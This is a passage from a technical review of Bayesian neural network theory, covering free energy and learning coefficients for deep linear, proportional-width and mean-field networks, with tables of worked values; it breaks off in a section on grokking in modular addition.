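The formula is exact for all n, D and H. The variable u is the mean squared readout weight, ‖a‖²/H, and it multiplies the whole kernel. The formula reduces an integral over H(D + 1) weights to a one-dimensional integral over u.

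The density of u is proportional to u^(H/2−1) e^(−Hu/2). Apart from a term of order log H, the free energy is therefore the minimum over u of

(H/2)(u − 1 − log u) + ½ log det(σ²I + uC) + ½ yᵀ(σ²I + uC)^(−1)y + (n/2) log 2π.

The first term penalizes moving u away from its prior value of 1. As in the replica calculation, the number of variables does not grow, so Laplace's method is accurate.

If the noise variance goes to zero and n is below D, the network fits every label exactly. Let s = yᵀC^(−1)y/n, which is the kernel scale that would maximise the evidence of a Gaussian process. Setting the derivative to zero gives

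1 − u = (n/H)(1 − s/u).

u stays at 1, the Gaussian-process value, when H is much larger than n, and approaches s when H is much smaller than n. If the labels come from a linear function whose weights have variance 4, then s is about 4, and u is 1.23 at n/H = 0.1, 2 at n/H = 1 and 3.26 at n/H = 10.

Li and Sompolinsky show that the mean prediction of the noiseless posterior does not depend on u, because u cancels. The posterior variance is proportional to u, so the test error of a single posterior draw, which includes this variance, increases with width if s < 1 and decreases if s > 1. Since u = 1 reproduces the Gaussian process, minimising over u can only lower the free energy, so to leading order a narrower network never has less evidence than an infinitely wide one. For s > 1, the narrower network has more evidence but a larger error per draw, because its posterior variance correctly reflects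 the larger scale of the true function.

The hidden layer changes more than the predictions do. A direct calculation for the noiseless case gives the average hidden kernel under the posterior, for a given u:

(1 − 1/H)C + yyᵀ/(uH).

The second term makes inputs with similar labels more similar in the hidden layer. In the example with n = H and s = 4, it contributes an eigenvalue of about 2 in the direction of the labels, compared with an average eigenvalue of 1 for C. The network therefore learns features from the task, but this does not change its mean prediction.

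### Depth times data divided by width

Bassetti and colleagues prove that the outputs of a linear network with L hidden layers of width H are exactly a mixture of Gaussians with covariance u_1u_2⋯u_L C, where the u's, one per layer, are independent and have the distribution above. With N outputs instead of one, each u becomes a random N × N Wishart matrix, the matrix version of a mean of squared Gaussians.

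For one output and no noise, Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, had already found the exact evidence in terms of Meijer G-functions, a family of special functions. They then evaluated it in several joint limits, with n/D fixed below one and errors of only logarithmic size. If L and n/H are fixed, all the layers have the same factor u, which solves

1 − u = (n/H)(1 − s/u^L),

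in agreement with Li and Sompolinsky. If L also grows and n is much smaller than H, the result depends on depth, data and width only through Ln/H, which Hanin and Zlokapa call the effective depth. The total factor u^L is then e^(tLn/H), where t solves s = (1 + t)e^(tLn/H).

The table gives the values of both formulas for s = 4. The savings are the reduction in free energy, in nats per data point, compared with an infinitely wide network of fixed depth.

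| Ln/H | Variance factor, one hidden layer | Savings | Variance factor, many wide layers | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 0.156 | 1.25 | 0.164 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.500 | 2.22 | 0.541 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 0.742 | 3.55 | 0.763 |
| 100 | 3.89 | 0.799 | 3.95 | 0.802 |
| Limit | 4 | 0.807 | 4 | 0.807 |

Making the network ten times deeper has nearly the same effect as making it a tenth as wide. As Ln/H grows, the evidence approaches that of a linear regression whose prior variance has been tuned to the data. The interpolating information criterion from the earlier section uses the same tuned variance, so to leading order it also describes very deep linear networks.

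Hanin and Zlokapa conclude that Bayesian model selection favors deep linear networks over shallow ones if the prior may not depend on the data. That is true within this family, but the benefit comes from learning a single number. A shallow linear regression with a broad prior on its overall variance would gain almost as much, with a free-energy penalty of order log n.

The adjustment also keeps deep networks from degenerating. If each weight has prior variance 0.9 instead of 1, 100 layers multiply the output variance of an infinitely wide linear network by about 0.00003. Li and Sompolinsky find that at finite n/H the posterior compensates for this shrinkage, so the predictive variance tends to a finite value as layers are added. For prior variances above 1, the posterior compensates only if the prior variance times (1 − n/H) is below 1. Otherwise the predictive variance grows exponentially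 with depth.

### The learning coefficient of the same network

The comparison with the fixed-dimension limit assumes positive noise variance. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives the exact learning coefficient λ of linear networks with any number of layers. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) notes that this result assumes a linear true function that the network can represent.

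For one output and a nonzero true function, Aoyagi's formula reduces to λ = D/2 at any depth and width, and biases add ½. A network with D = H = 1,000 and one hidden layer has d/2 = 500,500 but λ = 500. This is because the data depend on the weights only through the D coefficients of the linear function, whose prior is smooth and positive near a nonzero function. All other directions in weight space are redundant.

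When n is much larger than D, depth and width affect only the remainder. The data then measure D directions instead of n, so D replaces n in the equation for u. Suppose that D = 1,000, the noise variance is 1 and the true coefficients have variance 4. Compared with an infinitely wide network, one hidden layer of width 1,000 lowers the free energy by 500 nats, and width 100 lowers it by 742 nats. These differences do not keep growing with n, so Watanabe's formula includes them in its O_p(1) term. For comparison, λ log n is 6,908 nats at a million data points. In the proportional limit with n below D, the same differences are of order n and belong to the leading term.

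If the coefficients have variance 1, matching the prior, u stays at 1 and the width has no effect to leading order. The excess and λ(n) are then the same as in the earlier replica calculation for linear regression, where λ(n) approaches D/2 once n is much larger than D, so the two limits agree.

The comparison is more demanding when the true function is zero and H is below D, because the network is then more singular. Aoyagi's formula gives λ = H/2 with multiplicity L. The mixture of Gaussians explains both values. The prior probability that u_1 is below a small number ε is of order ε^(H/2), so the posterior can switch the network off by shrinking u_1, and with L factors there are L equally cheap ways to do so. For one hidden layer, the equation for u gives

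λ(n) = (H/2)(1 − u).

With D = 1,000, H = 100 and unit noise variance, u is about 0.005 at 100,000 data points, and λ(n) is 49.8, compared with λ = 50. An infinitely wide network has λ(n) of about 490 at the same n. So the formula for the proportional limit can also give the singular value of λ if there are enough data points per input dimension, even with only one per weight, as here.

Sampling can also recover Aoyagi's coefficients. Furman and Lau generated random deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, sampled near a known true parameter, and obtained estimates close to the exact λ. These results support their estimator, but a penalty term kept the samples close to the starting point, so the experiment does not show how the unrestricted posterior behaves at small n.

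### Nonlinear networks and the effective action

With a nonlinear activation, the Fourier step involves the sum of p_jφ(w·x_j/√D) over the training inputs. With a linear activation, this sum is exactly Gaussian. Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, treat it as Gaussian with a nonlinear one too, using a central limit theorem for dependent variables. They argue that this is justified for many activations and input distributions, at least when n is of order D, and conjecture that the result is exact in the limit for one hidden layer.

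They obtain the free energy from the stationary point of an effective action, which is a function of two scalars. Eliminating one scalar gives the formula for the linear network, with C now the kernel of the nonlinear activation. This version requires an activation whose average over a centred Gaussian is zero, such as the error function; other activations need extra terms.

The outputs of the finite-width network are Gaussian with a random overall variance, as in the linear case. Pacelli and colleagues describe the network as a Student-t process because (1 + pᵀCp/H)^(−H/2) has the form of a multivariate Student-t density, but this density is in the auxiliary variables p, not the outputs. When H is much larger than n, the factor becomes exp(−½ pᵀCp) and the outputs again follow a Gaussian process.

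They tested the theory on networks with one hidden layer and the error function as activation. The networks distinguished two classes of images from MNIST or from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs that they reduced to 784 grey pixels each. They trained the networks with Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent that samples the posterior, and averaged the test loss over 450 samples taken 10,000 steps apart. As predicted, the loss rose with width if s was below 1 and fell if s was above 1. They also checked, with 3,000 CIFAR10 images and 500 MNIST images, that a narrower prior on the readout weights reduced the loss at every width and made it less dependent on width.

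*Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (2024) ran further Langevin experiments on the same two data sets to test where the theory holds, and found that it captures the performance of such networks. Bassetti and colleagues describe the agreement as very accurate. But these experiments measured the test loss, which for noiseless labels depends on the width only through u. The agreement does not show that the posterior over hidden weights is right or directly test the predicted evidence.

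For several nonlinear layers, the derivation goes forward from the input and applies a Gaussian approximation at every layer, so Pacelli and colleagues present the result as approximate. Each layer has its own scale factor, which multiplies the kernel before the next layer transforms it. With a saturating activation, rescaling one kernel changes the shape of the next, so the data can affect the mean prediction as well as the variance.

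In an experiment with ReLU networks, using 100 training examples and n/H = 0.1, a finite network could beat the infinite-width prediction only on MNIST with fewer than three hidden layers. In deeper networks, repeated layers produced a kernel with eigenvalues close to zero, which pushed s above 1. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* proposes another approximate low-dimensional theory for deep nonlinear networks in the proportional limit.

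### Very deep networks with weak nonlinearities

An ordinary nonlinearity such as tanh shrinks the signal at every layer, because |tanh z| is smaller than |z|. In a very deep network with standard Gaussian weights, the final activations therefore tend to zero. A shaped network avoids this by weakening each layer's nonlinearity as the depth grows, so that the total effect over all layers stays finite.

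Hanin and Zlokapa (2024), in *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks*, use the activation t + ψt³/(3L), where ψ sets the strength of the nonlinearity. Their calculations are at a physicist's level of rigour and assume n < D, a restriction that they do not know how to remove. If H is much larger than L and n, the network is a kernel method that first replaces each input x by

x/√D · (1 − 2ψ‖x‖²/D)^(−1/2).

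Geometrically, this places the data on a sphere, a plane or a hyperbolic surface, depending on the sign of ψ.

The first correction in 1/H again has a strength of order Ln/H. For noiseless labels and a broad class of data distributions, it multiplies each transformed input by

1 + constant · (Ln/H) · xᵀΣx,

where x now stands for the transformed input and Σ for the covariance of the transformed data. Inputs along directions in which the data vary strongly get a different weight from the others. The posterior is therefore still that of a kernel method, but the kernel depends on the data, and its shape can change as well as its scale. If the variance is spread over so many directions that tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)² goes to zero, this effect disappears at first order. The network then gives the same posterior as a deep linear network applied to the transformed inputs.

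Hanin and Jiang (2026), in *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, made part of this theory rigorous and extended it to other smooth activations and to leaky ReLU, at any noise level. As L and H grow together, the random kernel's path from layer to layer converges to the solution of a stochastic differential equation in which depth acts as time and the final time is proportional to Ln/H. If the nonlinearity is much weaker than their scaling requires, the network behaves like a deep linear one. If it is much stronger, the limit is degenerate and no longer depends on L/H.

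The equation is hard to solve in general, so the explicit results are mostly expansions for small Ln/H. To first order, these confirm that the posterior corresponds to a data-dependent kernel, and they give a criterion for when greater depth increases the evidence. Hanin and Jiang take L and H to infinity first, with n fixed, and then let n grow. They expect the same answer if all three grow together but do not prove it. They also assume n < D, so their results do not cover the regime of many data points per input dimension, where λ(n) approached λ above.

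### Networks with separate branches

A network can learn more than one scale if it consists of separate parts. *When Narrower Is Better* (Zhang and Sompolinsky, 2024) studies networks whose output is a sum over branches, each with its own linear hidden layer of width H. The main example is a graph network in which each branch averages the inputs over neighbourhoods of a different size. Branch l has its own kernel C_l and its own factor u_l, so the total kernel is Σ u_lC_l, apart from a constant. Changing the ratios of the factors changes the shape of the kernel and hence the mean prediction.

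These changes raise the first term of the free energy less when branches are narrow. Doubling one u_l raises it by 0.6 nats if the branch has 4 neurons and by 157 nats if it has 1,024. In an infinitely wide network, the ratios cannot change. Zhang and Sompolinsky consider noiseless labels from a very wide teacher with the same branches as the student. They prove that, as n/H goes to infinity, the equations have a solution in which each student branch has the same strength as the corresponding teacher branch.

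They confirmed this by sampling the posterior of a two-branch network. At width 4, the readout weights of each branch had nearly the same mean square as the teacher's, after adjusting for the prior. At width 1,024, the two branches were almost indistinguishable and close to their infinite-width values. Although the theory assumes a large H, its predictions were accurate at width 4.

In these experiments, the squared error of the mean prediction increased with width, but for priors with small weight variance the posterior variance decreased with width, so a narrower network did not always have a lower test error. Narrow networks matched or outperformed wide ones when the error of the mean prediction dominated. On Cora, a benchmark graph of linked scientific papers, this error also increased with width, which suggests that the branches were not equally useful for that task.

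## What changes when the data grow as fast as the number of weights?

In the last section's limits, the number of data points per weight went to zero. A network with one hidden layer of width H and input dimension D has d ≈ HD weights. If H is proportional to D, then d grows like D², so n must also grow like D² for d to stay proportional to n. For D = 1,000 and H = 500, one data point per weight means 500,000 data points.

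The results below use the teacher–student setting of the replica calculations, in which the inputs are Gaussian and the teacher is a random network with the same architecture as the student.

### Why n proportional to D reveals only a linear function

Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2023), in *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, studied such networks with n and all widths proportional to D. Using a replica calculation, they predict that no method can do better than linear regression or a kernel method.

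The reason is easiest to see with one hidden layer and an activation φ that averages to zero over a standard Gaussian z. Split φ(z) into its best linear approximation μz, where μ = E[zφ(z)], and a remainder. The linear parts of all the neurons add up to a linear function of the input, which has only D coefficients. The remainders add up to a function with at least about D²/2 coefficients. If n is proportional to D, the data say almost nothing about that second function, and it acts as additional Gaussian noise. To leading order, the network therefore has the same free energy and the same optimal error as the model

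label = linear function of x + Gaussian noise of variance σ² + E[φ(z)²] − μ²,

where σ² is the original noise variance. For φ(z) = tanh(2z), the linear function accounts for 84% of the output variance, and the remaining 0.103 becomes noise.

This equivalence began as a conjecture, but Barbier, Camilli and colleagues report in *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) that it is now a theorem. *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (2025) proves it for deep networks of fixed depth when n grows no faster than D.

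The effective learning coefficient λ(n) follows from the optimal squared error ε, not counting label noise. When the predictive distribution is Gaussian, as all the theories in this section assume or predict,

λ(n) = (n/2) log(1 + ε/σ²).

With tanh(2z) and σ² = 0.1, ε levels off at 0.103 once n is much larger than D. λ(n) then grows as about 0.354n until there are enough data to detect the non-linear part of the teacher.

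### Quadratic neurons

In *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024) found the optimal error for n proportional to D² when the activation is a square. The output is the average of the squared inputs to the H neurons, each with a little noise. Expanding the squares shows that the output depends on the weight matrix W only through the D × D matrix S = WᵀW/H. After rescaling, each label is a noisy linear measurement Tr(ZS), where Z = (xxᵀ − I)/√D is known, so learning the network becomes a linear regression with the entries of S as the unknown coefficients.

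To leading order, the n labels are as informative as a single copy of S with a symmetric Gaussian noise matrix added to it. Let t be the strength of that noise, M the optimal squared error for S (summed over entries and divided by D), and Δ the variance of the effective label noise. Then

t = (Δ + 2M) D²/(4n),  M = t − (4π²/3) t² ∫ ρ_t(y)³ dy,

where ρ_t is the eigenvalue density of the noisy copy. In the first equation, uncertainty about S acts as further label noise. The second gives the error of optimal matrix denoising, which keeps the eigenvectors of the noisy copy and corrects its eigenvalues. A rank that grows with D causes no difficulty in this model, because Gaussian weights make the eigenvectors of S uniformly random.

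Maillard and colleagues prove only the denoising step. They derive the whole formula with the replica method and outline a proof that rests on two conjectures: that Z can be replaced by a Gaussian matrix, and that the known formula for regression extends to this prior on S. Barbier and colleagues cite a later rigorous result for the same network.

Without noise, the predicted error reaches zero at n = HD − H²/2 if H is at most D, and at n = D²/2 if H is larger. In both cases, this n equals the number of free parameters in S. For H = D/2, the predicted error reaches zero at 0.75 data points per weight.

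With noise, one can solve the two equations for large n/D² and obtain the limit of λ(n). It is half the same number:

λ(n) → ½(HD − H²/2) for H ≤ D,  D²/4 for H ≥ D.

In this model, the limit of many samples per weight recovers a singular coefficient, which agrees with fixed-dimension theory to leading order. Multiplying W by any H × H orthogonal matrix leaves S unchanged, so the optimal set is a smooth surface, and the loss grows quadratically only in directions perpendicular to it. For D = 1,000 and H = 500, λ is about 187,500, compared with d/2 = 250,000. For H = 2,000, λ is about 250,000 and d/2 is 1,000,000.

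Maillard and colleagues also built an algorithm that combines approximate message passing with the denoising formula. Its error matched the predicted optimum in simulations with D = 100 and 200, and they found no hard phase. Gradient descent from a random start on noiseless labels had almost exactly twice the optimal error, which is the error expected from a single draw from the posterior. Averaging the predictions of 64 runs brought the error close to the optimum, but with label noise the averaged predictions remained worse than optimal.

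### Other activations and the specialization transition

With most other activations, rotating the neurons into one another changes the output, so enough data can identify the individual neurons. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) proposed the first version of a theory for general activations, with a heuristic formula for the transition, in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*. *Statistical physics of deep learning* refines the theory and extends it to deeper networks. Both papers use the replica method and assume that the outputs of several posterior samples at the same new input are jointly Gaussian, an assumption the later paper checked in simulations.

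The theory for one hidden layer has two kinds of order parameter. One measures how well the student has learned the quadratic part of the teacher's function. The other, Q(v), is the overlap between the weight vectors of matching student and teacher neurons with readout weight v. With little data, every Q(v) is zero. The student has then learned the linear part of the function and some of the quadratic part, but none of the teacher's individual neurons. Barbier and colleagues call this phase universal because the error depends on the prior of the hidden weights only through its mean and variance. At a critical n, student neurons begin to align with the teacher's. This is the specialization already seen in committee machines of fixed width.

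For an odd activation, Gaussian hidden weights and readout weights all equal to one, their formula reduces to a minimisation over one number:

expected excess ≈ min over Q of [(n/2) log(1 + (g(1) − g(Q))/σ²) − (d/2)(Q + log(1 − Q))].

The function g(Q) is the covariance between the non-linear parts of φ(z) and φ(z′) for standard Gaussians z and z′ with correlation Q. The first term falls as the neurons align, and the second is the information needed to align them. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the theory is exact for activations without a quadratic part, and have a partial proof.

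The table evaluates this formula for tanh(2z) with D = 1,000, H = 500 and σ² = 0.1, so that d/2 is 250,000.

| n | Data points per weight | Q | λ(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1 | 0 | 177,000 |
| 1,750,000 | 3.5 | 0 | 620,000 |
| 1,800,000 | 3.6 | 0.84 | 378,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 6 | 0.95 | 301,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 20 | 0.99 | 263,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 200 | 0.999 | 251,000 |

Up to about 3.5 data points per weight, the optimal student predicts no better than a linear model. Its λ(n) rises to two and a half times d/2, drops at the transition and then approaches d/2 from above. For large n the formula becomes

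expected excess ≈ (d/2) log(n g′(1)/(dσ²)).

The logarithm's coefficient is d/2, as in regular models, and its argument is n/d, as in the earlier proportional limits. At ten million data points the excess is 1.13 million nats, while (d/2) log n is 4.03 million. Fixed-dimension theory also gives the regular coefficient here, because the teacher's neurons are all different and the best parameter is therefore unique except for the order of the neurons. The H! possible orders change the free energy by only about H log H.

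If the readout weights differ, neurons with large readouts specialize first. Four possible readout values produce two transitions, and Gaussian readouts produce a continuous series of them.

The theory is less certain when the activation has a quadratic part, as ReLU does. For purely quadratic networks, its equations seem to predict specialization when H is below about D, although the networks' rotation symmetry rules it out. Barbier and colleagues suspect numerical error but do not claim the theory is exact in such cases. The predicted free energy differs from the rigorous one by at most about 1%.

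### Deeper networks

With two hidden layers, the student can partly learn the product of the two weight matrices before it learns either factor, so the product needs its own order parameter. For a rescaled tanh, Gaussian readouts and both widths equal to D/2, the first layer specializes before the second, which does so at n ≈ 2.8D², or about 3.7 data points per weight.

For three or more hidden layers, Barbier and colleagues restrict the theory to activations with no linear or quadratic part. All layers then specialize at the same n, but the student recovers the layers nearest the input most accurately. Deeper teachers require more data per layer. In the limit of large n, this formula again gives a coefficient of half the number of weights, if the hidden weights are Gaussian.

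These are replica predictions too. The simulations that support them for three hidden layers are small, with D = 50 or 30.

### Do samplers and training algorithms reach the optimum?

Barbier and colleagues tested the theory with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a posterior sampler that uses gradients. For one hidden layer with D = 200 and H = 100, runs that started at the teacher's weights closely matched the error and overlaps predicted for the specialized solution. The prediction also held for inputs from MNIST images, except at small n, with labels still generated by a random network. Runs that start at the teacher's weights show that the theory describes the specialized part of the posterior correctly, but whether this part holds most of the probability must still be judged from the calculated free energies.

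From random starts, the sampler quickly reached the error of the universal phase and stayed there. With discrete readouts, its escape time grew exponentially with D. Adam, a standard training algorithm, also stalled, at the universal error for tanh(2z) and at twice that for ReLU. The tests with Gaussian readouts were inconclusive about whether specialization is hard to reach. With two hidden layers, the sampler could get as far as a state in which only the first layer had specialized.

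A run stuck in this way gives a misleading λ(n). In the example from the table, the universal error at three million data points corresponds to λ(n) = 1,063,000, about 3.5 times the equilibrium value. The discrepancy grows with more data for as long as the sampler stays stuck.

### A student wider than its teacher

Neither group's formulas cover a student with redundant neurons, because they assume that the teacher and student have equal widths and that the teacher is drawn from the student's prior. Barbier and colleagues say their approach can be extended to a mismatch between teacher and student.

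The extension would have to treat the readout weights differently. When the widths match, the H readouts are too few to affect the leading order, so Barbier and colleagues fix them at the teacher's values. A wider student can switch off a redundant neuron by setting its readout to zero, as in the network y = abx. If the teacher has H* neurons and the activation is tanh, this gives

λ ≤ ½[H*(D + 1) + (H − H*)].

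For D = 1,000, H = 500 and H* = 100, the bound is 50,250, about a fifth of d/2. The readouts account for most of the reduction in λ here, although they are negligible in the matched case.

For quadratic neurons with fixed readouts, one can calculate the fixed-dimension coefficient exactly. If H* is at most D and the noise is additive, then

λ = ½[H*D − H*(H* − 1)/2] + ¼(H − H*)(D − H*).

The second term comes from the redundant neurons, whose weights enter the loss to the fourth power. For the same sizes as before, λ is 137,525, compared with 187,625 for a teacher with 500 neurons. A proportional-limit formula for wider students should approach this value when n is much larger than D².

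The evidence on wider students in these works comes from training. For noiseless quadratic networks with H above D and a teacher with a small number H* of neurons, Maillard and colleagues cite a result that gradient descent exactly recovers the teacher once n exceeds (H* + 1)D − H*(H* + 1)/2. This threshold is far below the number of weights, but the result does not measure the volume of good parameters, which determines the free energy.

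Barbier and colleagues used Adam to train ReLU students wider than their 100-neuron teacher, with D = 200 and n = 160,000. A student with 500 neurons reached about 1.2 times the universal error instead of twice, which matches the error from averaging five posterior samples from the universal phase. The extra width lowered the error, but none of the students reached the specialized solution.

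## What is the free energy of a wide two-layer network in the mean-field limit?

To leading order, the free energy is the width H times a number found by minimising over distributions of a single neuron's weights. The mean-field limit sends H to infinity with the input dimension D fixed, whereas the last section's results let D grow with H. The true function also need not come from a network of the same width.

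### Counting the networks with a given distribution of neurons

Write the network as an average over its neurons,

f(x) = (1/H) Σ a_i φ(w_i·x),

and give the weights (a_i, w_i) of every neuron the same prior π, independently. The output depends on the weights only through the distribution ρ of the neurons, which records what fraction of them lie in each region of weight space. The same is true of the mean squared training error, E(ρ).

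To find the prior probability of ρ, suppose that there are only finitely many types of neuron and that type k has prior probability π_k. The probability that a fraction ρ_k of the neurons has type k, for every k, is

H!/∏(Hρ_k)! · ∏ π_k^(Hρ_k) ≈ exp(−H Σ ρ_k log(ρ_k/π_k)),

by Stirling's formula. The sum is KL(ρ‖π), the relative entropy of ρ to the prior. For 1,000 neurons of two equally likely types, the right side gives an 80:20 split a probability of e^(−193). Sanov's theorem extends this count to continuous weights.

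With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the likelihood contributes a factor exp(−nE(ρ)/(2σ²)). Define a temperature T = 2σ²H/n. Prior and likelihood together then give ρ a weight of about

exp(−(H/T) [E(ρ) + T·KL(ρ‖π)]).

The expression in square brackets is the free energy functional. For large H, its smallest value dominates the integral over ρ, so

F_n ≈ (H/T) · min over ρ of [E(ρ) + T·KL(ρ‖π)],

apart from the usual (n/2) log 2πσ².

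### The self-consistent minimiser

Setting the derivative with respect to ρ to zero gives a Gibbs distribution,

ρ*(a, w) ∝ π(a, w) exp((1/(σ²H)) Σ r_j a φ(w·x_j)),

where r_j = y_j − f(x_j) is the residual on data point j. Neurons whose outputs match the residuals become more common than under the prior. The residuals themselves depend on ρ*, so one has to solve for both together.

The solution is unique because the squared error is convex in ρ, since the output f is linear in ρ, and the relative entropy is strictly convex. The loss is not convex in the weights. For example, swapping two neurons turns one minimum into another but leaves ρ unchanged.

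In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren tested the self-consistency in a wide network with two inputs. After training it, they trained 2,048 new neurons separately, each reacting only to the output of the finished network. Together, the new neurons had the same clover-shaped distribution of weights as the old ones and reached a very similar loss. When Dmitry and Lauren used the output of a different network, the distributions did not match. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Mingard and colleagues (2025) derive the same kind of self-consistent theory for the posterior of non-linear two-layer networks.

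### How the data and the noise must scale

The prior penalises ρ by H·KL(ρ‖π), so the likelihood term is comparable to this penalty only if n/σ² grows in proportion to H. This happens if n grows like H at fixed noise variance, or if n is fixed and the noise variance shrinks like 1/H. Raising the likelihood to a power has the same effect as changing the noise. In the first case, n is proportional to the number of weights, d = H(D + 1), because D is fixed.

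If n/σ² grows more slowly than H, the temperature T goes to infinity and ρ* approaches the prior. If n/σ² grows faster than H, T goes to zero, and the posterior concentrates on the distribution closest to the prior among those with the smallest training error.

Replacing the factor 1/H in the output by 1/√H restores the kernel regime, because fitting a fixed data set then adds almost nothing to the free energy per neuron and ρ stays at π. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (2020) proves that the exact posterior over functions then converges to the Gaussian-process posterior. If n grows with H, the kernel's scale can also change, as described in the earlier section on proportional width.

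Statisticians also use "mean field" for an approximation that treats all weights as independent under the posterior, and this approximation behaves quite differently from the mean-field limit. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) study it with the 1/√H factor in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*. They prove that the best such approximation has a relative entropy to the prior that stays below a constant at every width. For odd activations, its predictions therefore approach the prior's as H grows, while the true posterior still fits the data.

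### Noisy gradient descent and finite width

Langevin dynamics moves each neuron uphill on log ρ*(a, w), computed with the current residuals, and adds Gaussian noise. As H goes to infinity, the distribution of neurons follows a deterministic equation. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) introduced this description of training. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* (Hu and colleagues, 2019) studied the first-order condition for the minimiser. It also proved that the functional converges to the loss alone as the temperature goes to zero, in a sense strong enough for its minimisers to converge to minimisers of the loss.

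Early proofs that the dynamics reach the minimiser gave no rate. Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, proved exponential convergence with an argument that he calls the "entropy sandwich". Let J be the free energy functional, and let ρ̂ be the Gibbs distribution computed from the residuals of the current ρ. Convexity gives

KL(ρ‖ρ*) ≤ (J(ρ) − J(ρ*))/T ≤ KL(ρ‖ρ̂).

The dynamics reduce J at a rate that depends on how far ρ is from ρ̂. If every ρ̂ satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality (a standard condition for fast mixing) with constant α, then J(ρ) − J(ρ*) shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2αt). But the usual lower bounds on α shrink exponentially as T falls, so convergence may be very slow at low temperature. Chizat also proved convergence when one lowers the noise at a suitable rate.

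Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, obtained convergence rates for both discrete training steps and continuous time. They also used ρ̂ to compute a duality gap, which measures in practice how far a training run is from the minimum.

A real network has a finite number of neurons, H. If they are independent draws from ρ*, the expected squared error in the output at x is the variance of a φ(w·x) divided by H. Neurons interact during training, so one has to prove that they stay nearly independent, a property called propagation of chaos. *Mirror Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) cites several papers on the error from having finitely many neurons, including one on bounds that hold uniformly over training time.

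Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, ask how wide a network must be to do what an infinitely wide one can. They measure difficulty by the reduced entropy, which is the negative log prior probability of reaching a given error, per neuron, as the width H goes to infinity. In a two-layer network, this equals the smallest KL(ρ‖π) between a neuron distribution ρ with that error and the prior π, by Sanov's theorem.

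For functions of D binary inputs and networks of fixed depth, if the reduced entropy is at most polynomial in D, then a network of polynomial width can closely match the infinite one at every input. The proof keeps a sample of the neurons, preserves their behavior in the few directions that the data have changed, and redraws the rest from the prior. Conversely, if a polynomial-width network with weights of polynomial size computes the function, its reduced entropy is polynomial, because a wide network can contain many noisy copies of each of its neurons.

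With polynomially many examples, infinitely wide mean-field networks therefore learn the same functions as polynomially wide ones. Kernel methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn parities, which small networks can compute. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that training finds the posterior or that their constants are practical.

### A linear example

Suppose φ is linear, every weight has a standard Gaussian prior, and the inputs are independent with unit variance. The true function is m·x, where m has length one. The network's coefficient vector is the average of a_i w_i, so an exact fit requires this average to equal m.

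The Gibbs distribution is proportional to π(a, w) exp(p a m·w) for some number p, which makes a and m·w positively correlated. The average of aw then has length p/(1 − p²). Setting this to one gives p = (√5 − 1)/2 = 0.618, and the relative entropy to the prior is

p + ½ log p = 0.3774.

With 1,000 neurons, the exact fit raises the free energy by 377 nats, compared with about 0.5 nats for the same function with the 1/√H factor. The mean squared readout weight rises from 1 to 1.618, so the neurons change even at infinite width. Bassetti and colleagues use large deviation theory to describe this effect in deep linear networks.

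The integral over weights reduces to a one-dimensional integral, as in the earlier section on linear networks, so we can check the approximation. The table uses D = 10, H = 1,000 and σ² = 1 and omits sampling noise. The fixed-dimension learning coefficient is λ = D/2 = 5.

| n | Mean-field term (nats) | Excess free energy (nats) | λ log n (nats) | λ(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 46 | 23 | 42 |
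| 1,000 | 236 | 240 | 35 | 102 |
| 10,000 | 359 | 373 | 46 | 23 |
| 100,000 | 376 | 401 | 58 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 377 | 415 | 69 | 5.2 |
| 100,000,000 | 377 | 438 | 92 | 5.0 |

When n is comparable to H, the mean-field term accounts for nearly all of the excess. Its slope against log n is H·E(ρ*)/T, which is proportional to H and need not be rational. When n is much larger than H, the mean-field term levels off at 377 nats, and the ten coefficients add about 5 log(n/H).

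Watanabe's formula is also correct here, but its bounded remainder tends to about 346 nats. The λ log n term exceeds that only beyond about 10³⁰ data points, or 10⁶² if H were 2,000. By contrast, λ(n) is within 4% of λ at n = H², or one million.

*Beyond NNGP* (2026) applies large deviation theory to wide Bayesian networks more generally. The rate functions it computes accurately predict finite-width behaviour, including non-Gaussian tails and departures from the Gaussian-process prediction.

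### Grokking in modular addition

In grokking, test error stays high long after the network has fitted the training data, then drops suddenly. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) explain this with mean-field theory in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. One of their two models learns addition modulo a prime P. The input encodes two numbers from 0 to P − 1, the hidden neurons square their inputs, and the P outputs should indicate the sum modulo P. The training set contains all P² pairs.

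They describe a neuron by the strength with which it responds to each number at each Fourier frequency. By symmetry, the different frequencies separate, and the error has the same shape as the target. When a neuron responds to both numbers with strength r at one frequency, minus the log-density is

P [r² − u a² r⁴ + (γ/3) r⁶],

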